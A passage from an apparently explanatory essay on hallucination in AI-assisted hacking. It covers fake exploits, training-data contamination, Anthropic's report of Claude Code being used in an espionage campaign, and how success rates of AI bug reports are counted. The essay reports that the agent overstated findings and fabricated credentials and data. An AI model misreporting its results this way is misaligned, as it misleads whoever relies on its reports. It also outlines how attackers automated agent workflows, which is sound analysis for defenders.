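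GreyNoise, which monitors attack traffic on the internet, had described the problem a year earlier from the point of view of people who write detection rules. In *The PoC Pollution Problem*, h0wdy and hrbrmstr (2025) list signs of generated exploits, including invented server addresses, wrong parameter names and mixtures of incompatible techniques. They don't estimate how common such exploits are, but h0wdy had come across two within two days.

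The first was a set of exploits for a flaw in a Cisco product. They targeted a different part of the software from the one in the original research. h0wdy thought working this out could have taken a whole day without help from VulnCheck's researchers. A defender who trusted the exploits might also have written a rule that checks the wrong address and misses real attacks.

In the second example, captured network traffic contained an exploit for another Cisco flaw, sent to the wrong address and with commands that the receiving system couldn't run as written. Horizon3, which had published the original exploit, confirmed that the attempt would fail. If a model wrote it, a hallucination had spoiled a real attempted attack. But GreyNoise inferred that a model was involved from oddities in the code, and people also write broken exploits.

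### Whether fake exploits could mislead later models

Developers train models on large amounts of public code, so fake exploits could end up in the training data of later models. Neither VulnCheck nor GreyNoise measured whether this has happened or how much harm it would do.

Fake exploits would most clearly affect a model's work on known vulnerabilities. If several of them repeat the same wrong server address, a model might remember it and use it confidently. Suppose a model remembers a supposed exploit for 40 of the 100 flaws in a test, and half of those exploits are fake. If the real ones always work and the fake ones never do, memory gives the model 20 successes instead of 40. Contamination would then inflate its score less, but the model would also be less useful against real unpatched machines. The wrongly labelled Linux kernel samples mentioned in the first section could mislead a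 model in the same way.

Fake exploits would also make contamination harder to measure. A developer who searched the training data for a CVE number might find dozens of repositories and conclude that the model had seen the answer, even though the repositories contained only summaries and no code.

The danger seems smaller for unknown vulnerabilities, because nobody can publish a fake exploit for a flaw that nobody has heard of. Models could still learn bad practices from fakes, such as printing a success message without testing anything. Developers can filter their training data, though, and GitHub has removed almost every malicious repository that VulnCheck reported. Training that runs a model's exploits and rewards the ones that work should also correct some of the false information the model has learned.

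An agent with web access faces a more immediate problem, because it can find a fake exploit without any retraining. A test will show that a broken exploit doesn't work, but some public exploits are malicious. Somebody took VulnCheck's scanner, added code that downloads and runs a hostile program, and republished it. An agent that tests whatever it finds could damage the machine it runs on.

### Claude's false claims in a real attack

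Attackers have little reason to publish their failures, so evidence about hallucination in real attacks is scarce. The best-known account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It describes an operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

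According to the report, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The attackers had to check its claims, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

An attacker can catch a false credential more easily than public information presented as new or secret. A program can test a credential in seconds. The public information is true, so somebody has to know, or look up, what was already public to spot the mistake. Rediscovery in vulnerability research is a similar problem.

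Anthropic doesn't say how often either mistake occurred, but its examples suggest that checking the agent's work was quick. In one, a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing work that had taken the agent one to four hours. The attackers' system also tested exploits and credentials automatically, which may be why people needed so little time. If these examples are typical, hallucination prevented the attackers from running the agent without supervision but added little to their workload.

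Several outside researchers doubted the report. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, finds it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than anyone else. The article also questions the value of so much automation when so few of the attacks succeeded. In heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Daniel Card calls the announcement a marketing stunt, and Kevin Beaumont objects that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the traces others could use to look for the same attackers.

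Beaumont's objection is the most serious, because outsiders can't check the account without such traces. The 80 to 90% figure deserves particular caution because it depends on what counts as tactical work. But the doubts are mostly about how autonomous and how important the attack was. They give little reason to reject the passage on fabrication, which reports a fault in Anthropic's own product and matches what Tentler says about his experience with models.

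The low success rate isn't good evidence about hallucination either. Most attacks on well-defended organisations might fail however accurate the agent is, and Anthropic was banning the attackers' accounts during its ten-day investigation.

### Later attacks with more automation

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some ran for hours or days with very little human supervision. The report's section on cyber operations doesn't mention Claude inventing results.

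The lack of any mention isn't evidence that the problem had ended. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, and the section focuses on what attackers achieved. An account written mainly to warn defenders could easily leave out an agent's false leads, even though they would matter to someone measuring the agent's reliability.

The section describes a lot of checking by attackers. One criminal group's system retested its agents' findings to confirm that the access worked before adding them to a report. A Chinese-speaking group instructed its agents to require evidence and tested exploits on its own copies of the target products. A lone political activist used agents to vet findings from different models. Attackers would build checks like these if models still made false claims, but a careful engineer might build them anyway.

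They also suggest that attacks could become more autonomous even if models hallucinated as often as before, because programs could reject false claims in place of people. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets, so any false claims the agents made didn't prevent serious harm. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results. This fits Anthropic's earlier view that full autonomy was out of reach, but it may only show that the attackers wanted to make those decisions themselves.

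These cases don't give an error rate either. One of the Chinese-speaking group's workflows produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-days in a month. The group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in its laboratory, but Anthropic doesn't say what share of the candidates were real. Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or Fable, its strongest models, so the cases show little about what the best models would get wrong.

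### How one model can produce very different records

The records would conflict even if everyone used the same model. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 claims about a program, and 100 of them describe real vulnerabilities. A check accepts 90% of those 100 and 5% of the other 900, leaving 90 vulnerabilities and 45 other claims. Suppose 30 of those 45 describe ordinary bugs.

| What the maintainers receive and count | Reports | Counted as good | Success rate |
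|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim, unchecked | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Only claims that passed the check | 135 | 90 | 67% |
| The same reports, with ordinary bugs also counted as good | 135 | 120 | 89% |
| The same reports from three people, with each vulnerability counted once | 405 | 90 | 22% |

Real figures vary for the same reasons. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, reports that about 15% of 809 findings from two AI tools led to fixes in curl. AISLE (2026), which made one of those tools, puts the share for its August 2026 scan at 28 of 29, counting ordinary bugs. The first figure covers both tools and a much longer list of potential issues, so the two figures don't show that AISLE's tool became six times as accurate.

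How carefully people check findings before submitting them depends on who has to deal with the mistakes. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a vendor, in which an AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much as the scan. A bounty hunter can leave that review to the maintainers. An attacker has to do the checking, because a false credential doesn't give access to anything, and so has a strong reason to automate it. Somebody who publishes a fake exploit to impress employers may gain more from a convincing description than from working code.

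The records also seldom show which model was used. Stenberg says that reporters rarely name theirs, and VulnCheck can only guess whether a model was involved. Curl's reports improved in March 2026, possibly because some reporters switched to a better model, others started running their exploits before sending them, or the least careful left when the payments stopped. Any of these changes would raise the confirmation rate, but only the first would mean that the models were hallucinating less.
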